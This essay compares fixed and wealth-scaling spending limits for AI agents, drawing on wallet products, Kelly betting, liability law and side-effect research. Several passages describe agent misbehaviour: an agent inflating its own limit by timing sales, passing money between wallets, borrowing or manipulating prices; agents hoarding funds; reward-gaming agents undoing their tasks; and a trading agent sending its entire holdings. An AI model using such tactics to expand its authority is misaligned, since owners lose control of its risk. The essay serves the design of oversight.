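# Should safety limits on AI agents scale with accumulated resources or stay fixed?

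## What a limit on an agent is made of

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal through actions such as calling online services, buying and selling, editing files and changing the settings of other systems. Its owner, the person or organisation it acts for, usually doesn't want to approve every step and has good reason not to approve everything in advance. Many owners therefore use a permission budget, which is a set of limits on what the agent may spend, hold, change or call before it must stop or ask. A fixed limit stays at a set number until a person with authority changes it. A live limit is one that the system keeps recalculating automatically from current conditions, such as how much money the agent has.

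Suppose a small manufacturer gives an agent $10,000 to buy components and trade surplus stock. The owner can let it commit up to $500 per action, or up to 5% of its current holdings per action. Both limits start at $500. If the agent's holdings grow to $20,000 after a good quarter, the fixed limit is still $500, but the percentage limit rises to $1,000. If its holdings instead fall to $5,000, the percentage limit drops to $250, while the fixed limit still allows $500, a tenth of everything left. An obvious objection to the fixed limit is that it ignores how much the agent has to lose. The objection to the percentage limit is that a richer agent can do more damage without anyone having decided to allow it.

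Companies already offer wallets for agents of this kind. Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, lists autonomous trading and budgeted purchasing among the uses of its agent wallets and advises owners to start trading strategies with small amounts. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents* describes a rival product that lets agents spend, earn and trade without a human approving each transaction.

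### The parts

A limit such as "$500 per action" has at least seven parts, and two limits with the same dollar amount can differ in any of them.

A limit first needs a quantity to cap, which here is money committed. Money is a poor measure of some kinds of harm, since an agent can restart a production server forty times and spend almost nothing. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a security design for agents that run cloud infrastructure. The design gives each agent and each session separate budgets for tool calls, system changes per time window, model tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) and spending. The quantity also needs a unit. Cobo, which makes wallets for agents, lets the owner state a cap in dollars or in units of the crypto token the agent is sending. Applying a dollar cap to a token transfer requires a price, so a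 cap fixed in dollars allows a different number of tokens when the price changes, and vice versa. If Cobo's price feed for a token fails, the system skips the dollar limit and the transfer goes ahead.

A spending cap's period matters as much as its amount. A daily cap of $500 that resets at midnight lets an agent spend $1,000 in two minutes, with one $500 purchase just before midnight and another just after. Cobo avoids this with rolling windows of one hour to 30 days, counted back from each operation. The period can also end with the task. In AWS's *Create a payment session*, the example session has a $100 maximum and expires after 60 minutes, and the service denies further payments once either limit is reached. Every session has a time limit, but the spending limit is optional.

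Three more parts determine whether a limit is fixed or live. The reference value is the quantity used to compute the limit, such as a starting balance, the current balance or the size of a market. A function turns the reference value into a limit ("take 5%"). The update interval is how often this happens, such as before every action, every night or once a quarter. Even a fixed limit was usually based on a reference value. For example, an owner might have picked $500 because it seemed sensible for an agent with $10,000, and the update interval is the time until the owner reconsiders it.

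A limit also depends on who may change it. At Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, only the human user can change the agent's caps per call or per session, or add funds. Fireblocks, a custody company for digital assets, tells its customers to require two approvers for any change to a spending rule. Circle emails the owner a one-time code, which protects the limit only as long as the agent cannot read that mailbox. Cobo's limits are final once the owner activates the mandate. These arrangements are sound for a fixed limit but insufficient for a live one, because anyone who can move the reference value can also move the limit. An agent under the 5% rule that trades its way from $10,000 to $20,000 doubles its own limit without changing the rule.

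The last part of a limit is what happens when an agent reaches it. A hard limit blocks the action, while a soft limit only warns or asks for review. Cobo offers both, with a cap that denies a transfer and a lower threshold that holds it for the owner's review. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing an agent down as it nears its daily budget and reserving abrupt cutoffs for individual runaway sessions.

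### Four formulas

L is the most the agent may commit in one action at time t. Most rules in use or under discussion take one of these forms or combine several.

- Fixed: L = c
- Live: L = k × W(t), where W(t) is the agent's current holdings
- Externally anchored: L = m × M(t), where M(t) is a quantity outside the agent's holdings
- Re-based: L = k × W(last review)

The letters c, k and m are constants the owner chooses. In the running example, c is $500 and k is 5%. For the third form, suppose that the components the agent trades have a daily market turnover of $50,000 and that the owner allows 1% of it, which again gives $500 on the first day. For the fourth, suppose the owner reviews the agent's holdings every 30 days and replaces the old reference value with the new one, a step called re-basing. The figures below are invented, but they show how soon the forms give different limits.

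| Day | Holdings W | Market turnover M | Fixed | Live | Externally anchored | Re-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 20 | $14,000 | $50,000 | $500 | $700 | $500 | $500 |
| 30 (review) | $16,000 | $40,000 | $500 | $800 | $400 | $800 |
| 45 | $8,000 | $30,000 | $500 | $400 | $300 | $800 |

By day 45 the agent has lost half of what it had at the review, and the re-based rule still allows $800, a tenth of what remains. Between reviews, a re-based limit behaves exactly like a fixed one and can become outdated in the same way. The externally anchored limit falls on day 30, although the agent is richer than ever, because the market has thinned and an order of a given size now moves the price more.

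W(t) also needs a definition. If it means cash, a $500 purchase lowers it by $500. If it means cash plus the market value of stock, a purchase at a fair price leaves it unchanged, and the agent can turn its entire cash balance into components without lowering its limit. The examples here use the broader meaning, except where they concern a wallet's spendable balance.

### The caps that owners can set today

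In current products, the owner mostly enters fixed amounts. Circle's wallets accept four limits, per transaction, per day, per week and per month, and each must be no larger than the next. Circle's instructions use 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 USDC as an example. An agent that always spent the maximum allowed would hit the daily cap after five payments and the weekly cap after four days. If the owner sets no limits, the default is 100 USDC a month. Where two rules overlap, the stricter one applies.

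Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's delivery network, announced a similar scheme in 2026. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes a main wallet for the human owner, who funds separate wallets for the agents and gives each one an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. The example budget is $100 a week. When spending reaches the limit, a human can raise it or add funds once. A one-time addition doesn't change the next week's limit, but a raise lasts until someone lowers it. As of August 2026, customers could reserve a name for their wallet but not yet pay with it.

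Some of these systems express limits as percentages, but those limits don't always change with the agent's current resources. Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, which covers agents on the company's data platform, describes how an owner can set an alert at 80% of the budget and a procedure that revokes access at 100%. Both are percentages of a fixed monthly number of credits, so they don't change with the agent's success. An administrator can restore access and set a second stop at 200%, and thresholds can go as high as 500%. Up to eight hours can pass between the overspend and the cutoff, or up to two with a faster setting. With an eight-hour delay, the manufacturer's agent, which places a $500 order every half hour, would place another sixteen orders worth $8,000 before a hard limit took effect.

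AWS asks for limits per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, with a check before each call. It also wants the checks outside the agent's own control loop, so that a manipulated prompt cannot get the agent to bypass them. TechInformed reported that AWS's payment service also works this way, with developers setting the session's limit before the agent runs and AWS enforcing it in the underlying infrastructure. The Fireblocks payment agent has no spending cap in its own code. The company tells customers to put every real limit in the signing service, which keeps working if an attacker takes over the machine the agent runs on.

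Where an owner sets several limits, an action must pass all of them. The most the agent can commit at a given moment is therefore

min(cap per action, what remains of the period's allowance, balance).

In Cobo's example, a $400 transfer is under the per-transaction cap but still fails because the 24-hour counter is nearly full.

### The balance as a limit

The third term in that expression is easy to overlook because no one writes it down as a rule. A wallet cannot pay out more than it holds, so its balance is a live limit with k equal to 100%, or L = W(t). An owner who funds a wallet and sets no other cap has chosen this limit, perhaps without noticing. Fireblocks states that a funded vault will pay whatever price a merchant quotes unless a separate rule forbids it. The company's software can check the balance before paying, but this only prevents it from signing payments that would fail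 for lack of funds.

For an agent that only spends, this live limit is benign because it starts at the amount the owner put in and goes down. Fireblocks advises keeping the balance small for that reason, and refilling it on a schedule to a working budget. Papper also argues for small wallets, because an owner can worry less about an agent with $10 than one with $1,000, and $10 buys many trials of a service that costs a few cents.

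When an agent's balance is its limit, each payment it earns raises that limit without anyone deciding to raise it. Coinbase suggests that owners build paid services for other agents to buy, and a trading agent takes in money every time it sells. If the manufacturer's agent accumulates $40,000 in cash and has no cap besides its balance, one mistaken payment can be $40,000. Scheduled refills do not prevent this, because they top up a low balance but take nothing from a high one. The owner would also have to withdraw the surplus or set a cap.

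In a February 2026 incident, an agent's balance was the only effective limit on what it could send. Lobstar Wilde, a crypto-trading agent built by the OpenAI engineer Nik Pash, came across a social-media post asking for 4 SOL, then worth about $310, to treat an uncle's tetanus. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the agent instead sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, 5% of the total supply. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000 and describes it as the agent's whole holding of the coin. A $500 cap would have stopped the transfer. A cap of 5% of holdings would also have stopped it, but would still have allowed the agent to send about $22,000. Even that figure is uncertain, because the tokens' paper value differed greatly from what a sale would have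 brought in. Any live limit is subject to the same uncertainty about W(t).

### From one payment to many

A cap on single payments does not limit the number of payments. If the agent makes n payments under a cap L, the total can reach n × L unless the owner also caps n or the total. Twenty payments of $500 would empty the manufacturer's $10,000 account, and each would be within the limit. The 5% rule drains a cash balance more slowly because each payment lowers the next limit, but the owner still needs a cap per period to know in advance the most the agent could spend in a day.

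An agent can still exceed a period cap by making several payments at once. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* points out that agents often act in parallel, so several payments can each pass a check against an allowance that none of them has yet reduced. If $500 of the day's allowance remains and the agent sends three $400 orders at once, each can pass the check even though they total $1,200. Cloudflare had not published how its allowance would handle this case. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a software library that enforces rules on agents from outside the model, avoids the problem by switching off parallel tool calls, so that each call starts from the state the previous one left. Circle addresses a related gap by counting the full authorised amount against the limit as soon as an agent authorises another party to withdraw tokens. The limit does not cover withdrawals under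 authorisations that already exist, because the other party can make them outside Circle's system.

InfoQ's larger complaint is that wallet providers present budgets as policies. An allowance or a maximum size checks each payment on its own. Limits on amounts cannot express many of the rules a company cares about, which concern how payments relate, such as not paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour or asking before the first purchase from a new merchant. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent buys from a cheaper seller instead, it spends less than its limit but still exceeds its authority. Neither a fixed limit of $500 nor a live limit of 5% would catch that, so choosing between fixed and live limits settles only part of what a permission budget has to do.

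### Budgets for helpers

When an agent hands work to other agents and each helper inherits the same limit, the total allowed grows with the number of helpers. Ten helpers with a daily cap of $500 each can spend $5,000 a day. Fireblocks and Cloudflare both give every agent a separate wallet, which keeps a compromised agent from reaching the others' money but leaves the owner to monitor total spending.

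In Concordat, any budget an agent grants to a helper is deducted from its own, so the total stays the same. A parent with B that grants b keeps B − b. Budgets cover model tokens, tool calls and dollars, and a helper cannot have an unlimited budget for anything on which its parent has a limit. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10,000 could grant a helper −$200 and end up with $10,200. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next release, along with a fault that let agents keep running after their dollar budget had run out.

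That rule conserves totals, but caps per action divide differently, and the two rules in the running example again give different results. Suppose the agent passes $4,000 of its $10,000 to a helper. Under the 5% rule, the parent may now commit $300 per action and the helper $200, for the same total of $500. Under the fixed rule, each may commit $500, so together they can risk $1,000 in a single step unless the owner divides the cap. The 5% rule has this advantage only if each agent's limit depends on its own holdings. If the system computes 5% of the group's combined wealth for every member, each gets $500 again. An externally anchored limit has the same weakness, since ten helpers each allowed 1% of the market can together take 10% of it.

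## How losses grow under fixed and proportional limits

Suppose the manufacturer's agent falls for a fraud and pays a fake supplier ten times in a row, each time sending the most its limit allows. Starting from $10,000, it loses $5,000 under the $500 limit. Under the 5% limit it loses about $4,013, because the payments shrink from $500 to about $315 as its balance falls.

The owner chose both limits with $10,000 in mind, and at that size they give similar results. At other sizes they don't.

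| Starting holdings | Losses in a row | Lost under the $500 limit | Lost under the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | $5,000 (50%) | $4,013 (40.1%) |
| $100,000 | 10 | $5,000 (5%) | $40,126 (40.1%) |
| $2,000 | 4 | $2,000 (100%) | $371 (18.5%) |

The last row stops at four losses because by then the agent with the fixed limit has nothing left. In general, after n total losses from starting holdings W₀, the agent has lost

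- Fixed: min(n × c, W₀)
- Live: W₀ × (1 − (1 − k)ⁿ)

Ten losses at 5% take 40.1% of the fund, whether it starts with $2,000 or $2 million. An agent that starts with about $12,461 loses the same amount over ten losses under either rule, and a richer agent loses more under the percentage limit. Most bad purchases are not total losses. If the agent recovers half of each payment, c and k both halve in the formulas, and ten bad purchases from a starting balance of $10,000 cost $2,500 under the fixed limit and about $2,237 under the live percentage limit.

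Owners set limits for the times when an agent isn't prudent, so the maximum matters even though a prudent agent with $2,000 wouldn't put a quarter of it into one order.

Fixed stakes can ruin even an agent that wins more often than it loses. If an agent keeps staking $500 at even money indefinitely and wins 53% of the time, its chance of eventually losing everything is 0.47/0.53 raised to the power of the number of stakes it can afford at the start. With $2,000, or four stakes, that chance is 62%. With $10,000 it is 9%, and with $100,000 it is less than one in ten billion. The same $500 limit is therefore much more dangerous for the owner when the agent has less money.

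Under a percentage limit, the fund shrinks gradually instead of suddenly running out. At 5%, it takes 14 consecutive losses of the full stake to halve the fund and 90 to bring it below 1% of its starting value. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, points out that someone who always stakes a fixed fraction below 100% can never reach exactly zero, provided that money is infinitely divisible. A minimum bet makes ruin possible again, although the chance is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the starting capital. A minimum order would more likely stop the purchasing agent than ruin it. If no supplier accepts orders under $50, the 5% rule prevents the agent from buying once its holdings fall below $1,000, which many owners would consider a good outcome. Borrowing is a more serious problem because, as Thorp notes, a trader who buys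 on credit or sells short can lose much more than the amount staked, so a 5% stake no longer limits the loss to 5%.

### The case for a constant share

The best argument for letting a limit scale comes from the theory of gambling. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers know them. The wire is noisy, so some results are wrong. How much should the gambler stake if he can bet at even money?

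Staking everything each time gives the highest average result. That average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, however, and a gambler who carries on this way will go broke with probability one. Kelly looked at the long-run growth rate instead. If the gambler always stakes a share f of his capital, each win multiplies it by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. With p as the chance of winning and q = 1 − p as the chance of losing, the growth rate per bet is

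g(f) = p × log(1 + f) + q × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p − q. For a bet that pays b dollars of profit for each dollar staked, the best share is

f = p − q/b

Kelly showed that a bettor who bets this share will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different constant share, and stay ahead.

Thorp applies Kelly's rule to an even-money bet with a 53% chance of winning. The best share of the bettor's money to stake is 0.53 − 0.47, or 6%. A bettor with $10,000 should stake $600, then $636 after a win or $564 after a loss. If the bettor stakes 6% each time, the money doubles in about 385 bets.

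If the agent really has such an edge, a fixed limit reduces how much its owner earns. In the running example, the agent starts with $10,000, and both limits start at $500 and earn an average of $30 on the first bet. After 1,000 bets at the maximum, the agent typically has around $40,000 under the fixed limit and $57,600 under the 5% limit. After 2,000 bets, the figures are about $70,000 and $332,000.

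The same formula shows that a percentage limit can be too high. Thorp calculates that an agent with a 53% chance of winning will drive its capital towards zero if it stakes more than about 12% each time, even though every bet is favourable. This threshold is lower when the edge is smaller. If the agent wins only 51% of its even-money bets, the best stake is 2% of the fund, and anything above roughly 4% shrinks the fund in the long run. Such an agent could therefore keep every bet within the 5% limit and still lose most of its fund over time.

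### What the result depends on

Kelly's analysis requires that the bettor be able to reinvest profits and vary the stake. He also described a gambler who can do neither, because his wife lets him bet one dollar a week and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return. His dollar is a fixed limit, and an owner who regularly withdraws an agent's profits puts the agent in much the same position. The profits may still be useful to the owner, but the agent's fund doesn't compound, so a larger limit can't make it compound faster.

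*Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) sets out the other standard assumptions: the bets are independent and have the same distribution of returns, a loss can't exceed the stake, and nobody borrows. Independence is doubtful for software, because an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice will probably misread that supplier's next one. This makes the ten-loss run at the start of this section far more likely than it would be if the losses were independent.

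The bettor must also know the odds and have an edge. Without an edge, p − q/b is zero or negative, and the best limit on betting is zero. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find an edge and use it. It gave each agent a bankroll, historical data and real bookmakers' odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with the goal of maximising long-run growth. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit, and several models went bust in some runs. The bookmakers' margin of around 5.3% made the market hard to beat.

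Grady and colleagues required at least one bet on each matchday but allowed bets of a penny. An agent that staked a penny on each of the 120 matchdays would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220, which is better than any model's average result. The models staked substantial shares of their money on bets where they had no advantage. These were early 2026 models betting on football, so the results may not apply to later models or to procurement. But an owner who wants to use Kelly's result to justify a percentage limit needs evidence that the agent makes money at the task it will be given.

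### Staking less than the formula

Even bettors with a real edge don't know exactly how large it is. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) lists sensitivity to estimation errors as one of the two main criticisms of Kelly's rule, along with large short-term risk.

Betting too much does more harm than betting too little. Suppose a bettor's true edge is half what he thinks it is. In Thorp's approximation, staking the full Kelly share then produces no growth and increasingly wide swings in his capital, while staking half of it maximizes growth. If his original estimate was correct, the half stake still earns three quarters of the maximum growth and reduces the chance of ever losing half the starting capital from 1/2 to 1/8. Thorp expects bettors to overestimate their edge more often than they underestimate it, partly because they mistake luck in old data for a pattern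 and partly because a method that works attracts competitors.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) cuts the stake by multiplying the Kelly share by s²/(s² + τ²), where s² measures how much true edges vary and τ² measures the error in estimating them. When the two are equal, the factor is one half, and a full Kelly stake on the raw estimate has zero expected growth. Shrinking the estimate by the same factor and then staking the full Kelly share gives the same stake, so a bettor who shrinks both the estimate and the Kelly share counts the uncertainty twice.

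Short-term risk is another reason to stake less. Hakobyan and Lototsky consider an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning, for which the Kelly share is 50%. Cutting the stake to about 20% lowers the growth rate per bet from 0.13 to 0.08, but the variance of that growth falls from 0.22 to 0.03.

### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, the economist Paul Samuelson (2011) accepted that a Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer in a long sequence of bets. But he objected that this doesn't mean everyone should bet that way, because unlikely bad outcomes remain possible after any finite number of bets, and people differ in how much they mind them.

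Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's rule but agrees with this point and illustrates it with a simulation. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. Over 1,000 runs, full Kelly betting had a median result of $17,269 and a worst result of $18, and 166 runs ended with more than a hundred times the starting money. Half Kelly had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145. It ended ahead in 954 runs, compared with 870 for full Kelly.

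In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) generalize Paul Samuelson's argument. They study an investor who must choose a policy once, at the start, and keep to it over a long period, as an owner does by setting a percentage and leaving it alone. If the investor is strongly risk-averse, the best policy is the one suited to an unusually bad run of outcomes, even though the chance of such a run shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer. So an owner still has to decide how bad a result would be acceptable, even if the agent will operate for a long time.

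Paul Samuelson's paper also bears on how the limit should change with wealth. If the benefit an owner can get from money has a maximum, and losing everything is bad but not infinitely bad, risking a constant share of wealth is never optimal. The best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly's rule when wealth is low and less when it is high. An owner with these preferences has a selfish reason to let the agent's limit grow more slowly than its holdings.

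### Whose loss the limit bounds

Kelly's gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his own capital, and the agents in KellyBench received a reward equal to the change in the logarithm of their bankroll. Neither quantity includes anyone else's losses. Leaving them out is reasonable for a bet, since the other side agreed to the odds, but less reasonable for an agent that sells parts to customers, trades in a small market or changes systems that other people rely on.

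Suppose each dollar the agent commits can do up to h dollars of damage to outsiders. The worst outside damage from one action is h × 0.05 × W under the 5% limit, which doubles whenever the agent's holdings double. It stays at h × $500 under the fixed limit. The agent that turned $10,000 into $332,000 would have a 5% limit of about $16,600 per action. Its owner still risks a twentieth of the fund each time, but outsiders face 33 times as much potential damage as at the start.

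In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed a related gap in accident law, where people and firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is all he can lose. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In his model, when injurers must pay for accidents regardless of fault, those with assets below a certain level take no care, and above that level care increases with wealth. A percentage limit is tightest when the agent has almost no money, which is also when an owner liable only up to the value of the agent's fund would have the least reason to supervise it. An owner with other assets that a court could reach would have more reason to be careful.

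One argument for scaling is that if wealthier actors can pay for the harm they do, perhaps they should have more freedom to take risks. Shavell (2005) found that requiring a minimum level of assets before anyone may engage in a dangerous activity reduces how often people engage in it excessively. But such rules also shut out some people with fewer assets whose activity would be worthwhile.

But a percentage limit is a poor way to apply that idea. An agent that has just lost a 5% stake has 19 times that stake left, so it can compensate outsiders only if h is 19 or less, however rich it is. Under a $500 limit, the money available for compensation grows as the agent gets richer, while the possible damage from one action stays the same. An owner who wants the agent to be able to pay for its mistakes would do better to require a reserve based on the possible harm, though money paid afterwards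 doesn't fully remedy an injury.

How much this matters depends on h, which varies greatly between actions. Suppose an agent with $100,000 uses its 5% limit to buy $5,000 of standard bearings from a large distributor, paying the list price in advance. If the bearings turn out to be the wrong size, the owner has wasted $5,000, but the distributor has its money and other customers can still buy bearings. Outsiders are no worse off than they would be after a $500 mistake, so a fixed $500 limit would protect only the owner, who might reasonably prefer the percentage.

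The same $5,000 order can affect other people if the market is small. In the components market, where daily turnover is $50,000, it would be a tenth of the day's trade and might well move the price for everyone else. Grady and colleagues describe how the professional gambler Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races, staked less than the Kelly share and also limited his bets because of their effect on the market. He couldn't judge from his wealth alone how large a bet the market could absorb. Financial regulators tie some position limits to market size for a similar reason.

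An agent with little money can also do great harm. Suppose the manufacturer's agent is down to $1,000, so its 5% limit is $50. The surplus stock includes some pressure-relief valves that failed inspection and are worth $40 as scrap. The agent lists them as new and sells them to a company that runs boilers. The sale is within the limit, but one faulty valve could injure someone or destroy a building. Cutting the limit to 1% would block this sale but still let the agent sell a single $10 valve.

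Some harmful actions, such as deleting a customer database, require no spending. They need separate limits that don't depend on the agent's balance.

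## How a moving reference value lets risk climb step by step

Suppose the manufacturer reviews its agent's $500 limit once a month, and each review allows 10% more than the last value. A step from $500 to $550 looks trivial, but after 24 reviews the limit is $4,925, about 9.8 times the original. A limit that rises easily and rarely or never comes back down is called an upward ratchet.

Most of that growth comes from calculating each increase from the previous limit. If each review added 10% of the original $500 instead, the limit after two years would be $1,700.

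| Reviews so far | 10% of the last value each time | 10% of the original value each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 |
| 6 | $886 | $800 |
| 12 | $1,569 | $1,100 |
| 18 | $2,780 | $1,400 |
| 24 | $4,925 | $1,700 |

The size of a step means little unless the owner also knows how often the limit rises. A limit that rises by 1% a day grows almost 38-fold in a year.

A reviewer who compares each new limit only with the previous one sees the same 10% increase 24 times. One who also checks the original limit will notice at the eighth review that it has more than doubled. The larger limit may well be right, since a business that has grown tenfold probably needs bigger orders, but nobody ever had to decide whether a single action of nearly $5,000 was acceptable.

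An upward ratchet can also work without a generous reviewer. In the earlier example, the agent had $16,000 at its day-30 review and $8,000 on day 45. If its holdings are still $8,000 at the next review, an ordinary re-based rule cuts the limit from $800 to $400. Many owners would raise the reference value after a good month and simply not get round to lowering it after a bad one. The limit then becomes

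L = k × (the highest W at any review so far)

Luck alone can raise this limit. An agent whose holdings swing between $8,000 and $16,000, with no lasting growth, will eventually be reviewed when it holds $16,000 and get a permanent limit of $800. When its holdings fall back to $8,000, that limit is 10% of them, twice the 5% the owner chose.

### How an agent can raise its own limit

An agent can raise a limit that depends on its own holdings in several ways. The owner intends it to do so by earning money. If the limit changes only at a review, timing also matters. Suppose the owner counts only cash, and the agent has $4,000 in cash and $6,000 in stock, so its limit is $200. If it sells the stock just before the review and buys it back afterwards, its limit for the next 30 days is close to $500. The agent loses only the cost of the two trades.

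Transfers can have the same effect. A customer's $10,000 deposit for parts not yet delivered raises a 5% limit by $500, even though the agent may have to refund it. Several agents can also count the same money. If five agents have their reviews on different days, they can pass the same $10,000 from wallet to wallet so that it counts toward each agent's reference value for the following month. Their limits then rise by a combined $2,500, a quarter of the sum they shared.

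Borrowing raises the limit if the owner counts the agent's assets without subtracting its debts. An agent with $10,000 that borrows another $10,000 raises its limit from $500 to $1,000. Suppose a lender will lend 80% of the value of any stock the agent buys. The agent can put its $10,000 into stock, borrow $8,000 against it, buy more stock, borrow against that, and so on. Its assets approach $10,000 / (1 − 0.8), or $50,000. The limit approaches $2,500, which is a quarter of the agent's own money.

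The cheapest way to raise the limit is to change the price at which the owner values the agent's stock. Suppose the agent has $2,000 in cash and 2,000 surplus fittings, valued in its accounts at the last traded price of $4. It buys one more fitting for $8. At the new price its stock is worth $16,008, its holdings come to $18,000, and its limit rises from $500 to $900. Such valuations can be imprecise even when nobody is trying to manipulate them, as with Lobstar Wilde's tokens.

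An owner can close most of these gaps by subtracting debts and deposits, averaging holdings over the month and taking prices from an independent source. The agent can still raise its limit by earning money, which is the hardest method to object to.

A limit that rises with an agent's holdings gives the agent a reason to keep money its task doesn't require. Suppose a supplier offers a discount on orders of $800 or more. Under a fixed $500 limit, the agent has to ask the owner for permission. Under the 5% rule, it can also raise its own limit to $800 by building its holdings up to $16,000. Every $1,000 of profit it pays the owner lowers the limit by $50. An instruction to buy cheaply and the ability to work out what its limit depends on are enough to give the agent this reason, even if it has no wish for power. An agent with a fixed limit still has other reasons to accumulate money, which is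 useful for many things, but a larger balance doesn't raise its limit.

### JPMorgan's London Whale

The best documented case of people changing the measurement behind their own limit comes from banking. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank hadn't lent out, made the trades from London. Its positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a long account, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March 2013.

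According to the subcommittee, the portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and reached $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. The office had a $95 million limit on its value-at-risk, an estimate of the most it would expect to lose in a day, excluding the worst few days. In January 2012 it went over that limit and helped push the whole bank over its own $125 million limit for four days. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month a new risk model took effect, and the office's reported value-at-risk fell by about half overnight. The breach ended without the office having to sell anything, and the office went on to take more risk.

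An analyst inside the office had developed the model. The bank later found that the model depended on error-prone manual data entry and had mistakes in its formulas. In May the bank went back to the old model.

The $95 million limit never changed, but if a new model halves the measured risk of the same positions, the limit allows positions that the old model would have put at about $190 million. So the risk allowed under a fixed limit can climb too, if the people or programs subject to the limit can influence how the owner measures what it caps.

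The model was one cause among several. The portfolio had already grown more than tenfold in 2011, before the change. The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's other limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. By mid-April the portfolio exceeded the limit on its sensitivity to credit spreads by more than 1,000%. Another measure had projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year, a figure that a senior risk manager called "garbage". In practice the limits were soft, because breaches led to notices and discussions while trading continued. The traders also put favourable prices on their positions, and the bank later restated its first-quarter results to show another $660 million of losses.

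### Where to measure change from

Researchers on AI side effects have studied a closely related problem. Measuring how much an agent has changed its environment requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what the agent does. They mostly study reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If such an agent gets reward only for carrying a box across a room, it has no reason to walk around a vase in its path.

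Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for changing the environment:

total reward = r(s, a) − β × d(new state; baseline state)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, d measures how far the new state deviates from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One proposed measure of deviation, relative reachability, calculates how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages the results. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. If a task requires some damage, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the reward can outweigh the penalty.

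The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It causes trouble when the world changes for reasons other than the agent's actions. In one of the paper's small grid-based test environments, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is only to walk to a goal square, but the penalty gives it a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the world can't return to its starting state once the customer eats the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Agents with this baseline and the relative-reachability penalty scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

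Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it creates a different problem when the agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. The agent can therefore do best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. In the experiments, agents did this under several versions of the penalty, but not under those that applied only to irreversible changes.

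The 2018 paper got its best results with a baseline measured from the previous step. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. Because some damage is delayed, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing after its latest action, and compares that with what would happen if it had skipped that action too.

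Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that under this baseline an agent can lose its reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. In the paper's example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalised for the future broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes the door. Once it is outside with the door open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no further reason to prevent the damage. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent stayed at home, the vase is still intact, and closing the door avoids that penalty. The paper therefore recommended going back to measuring from the beginning.

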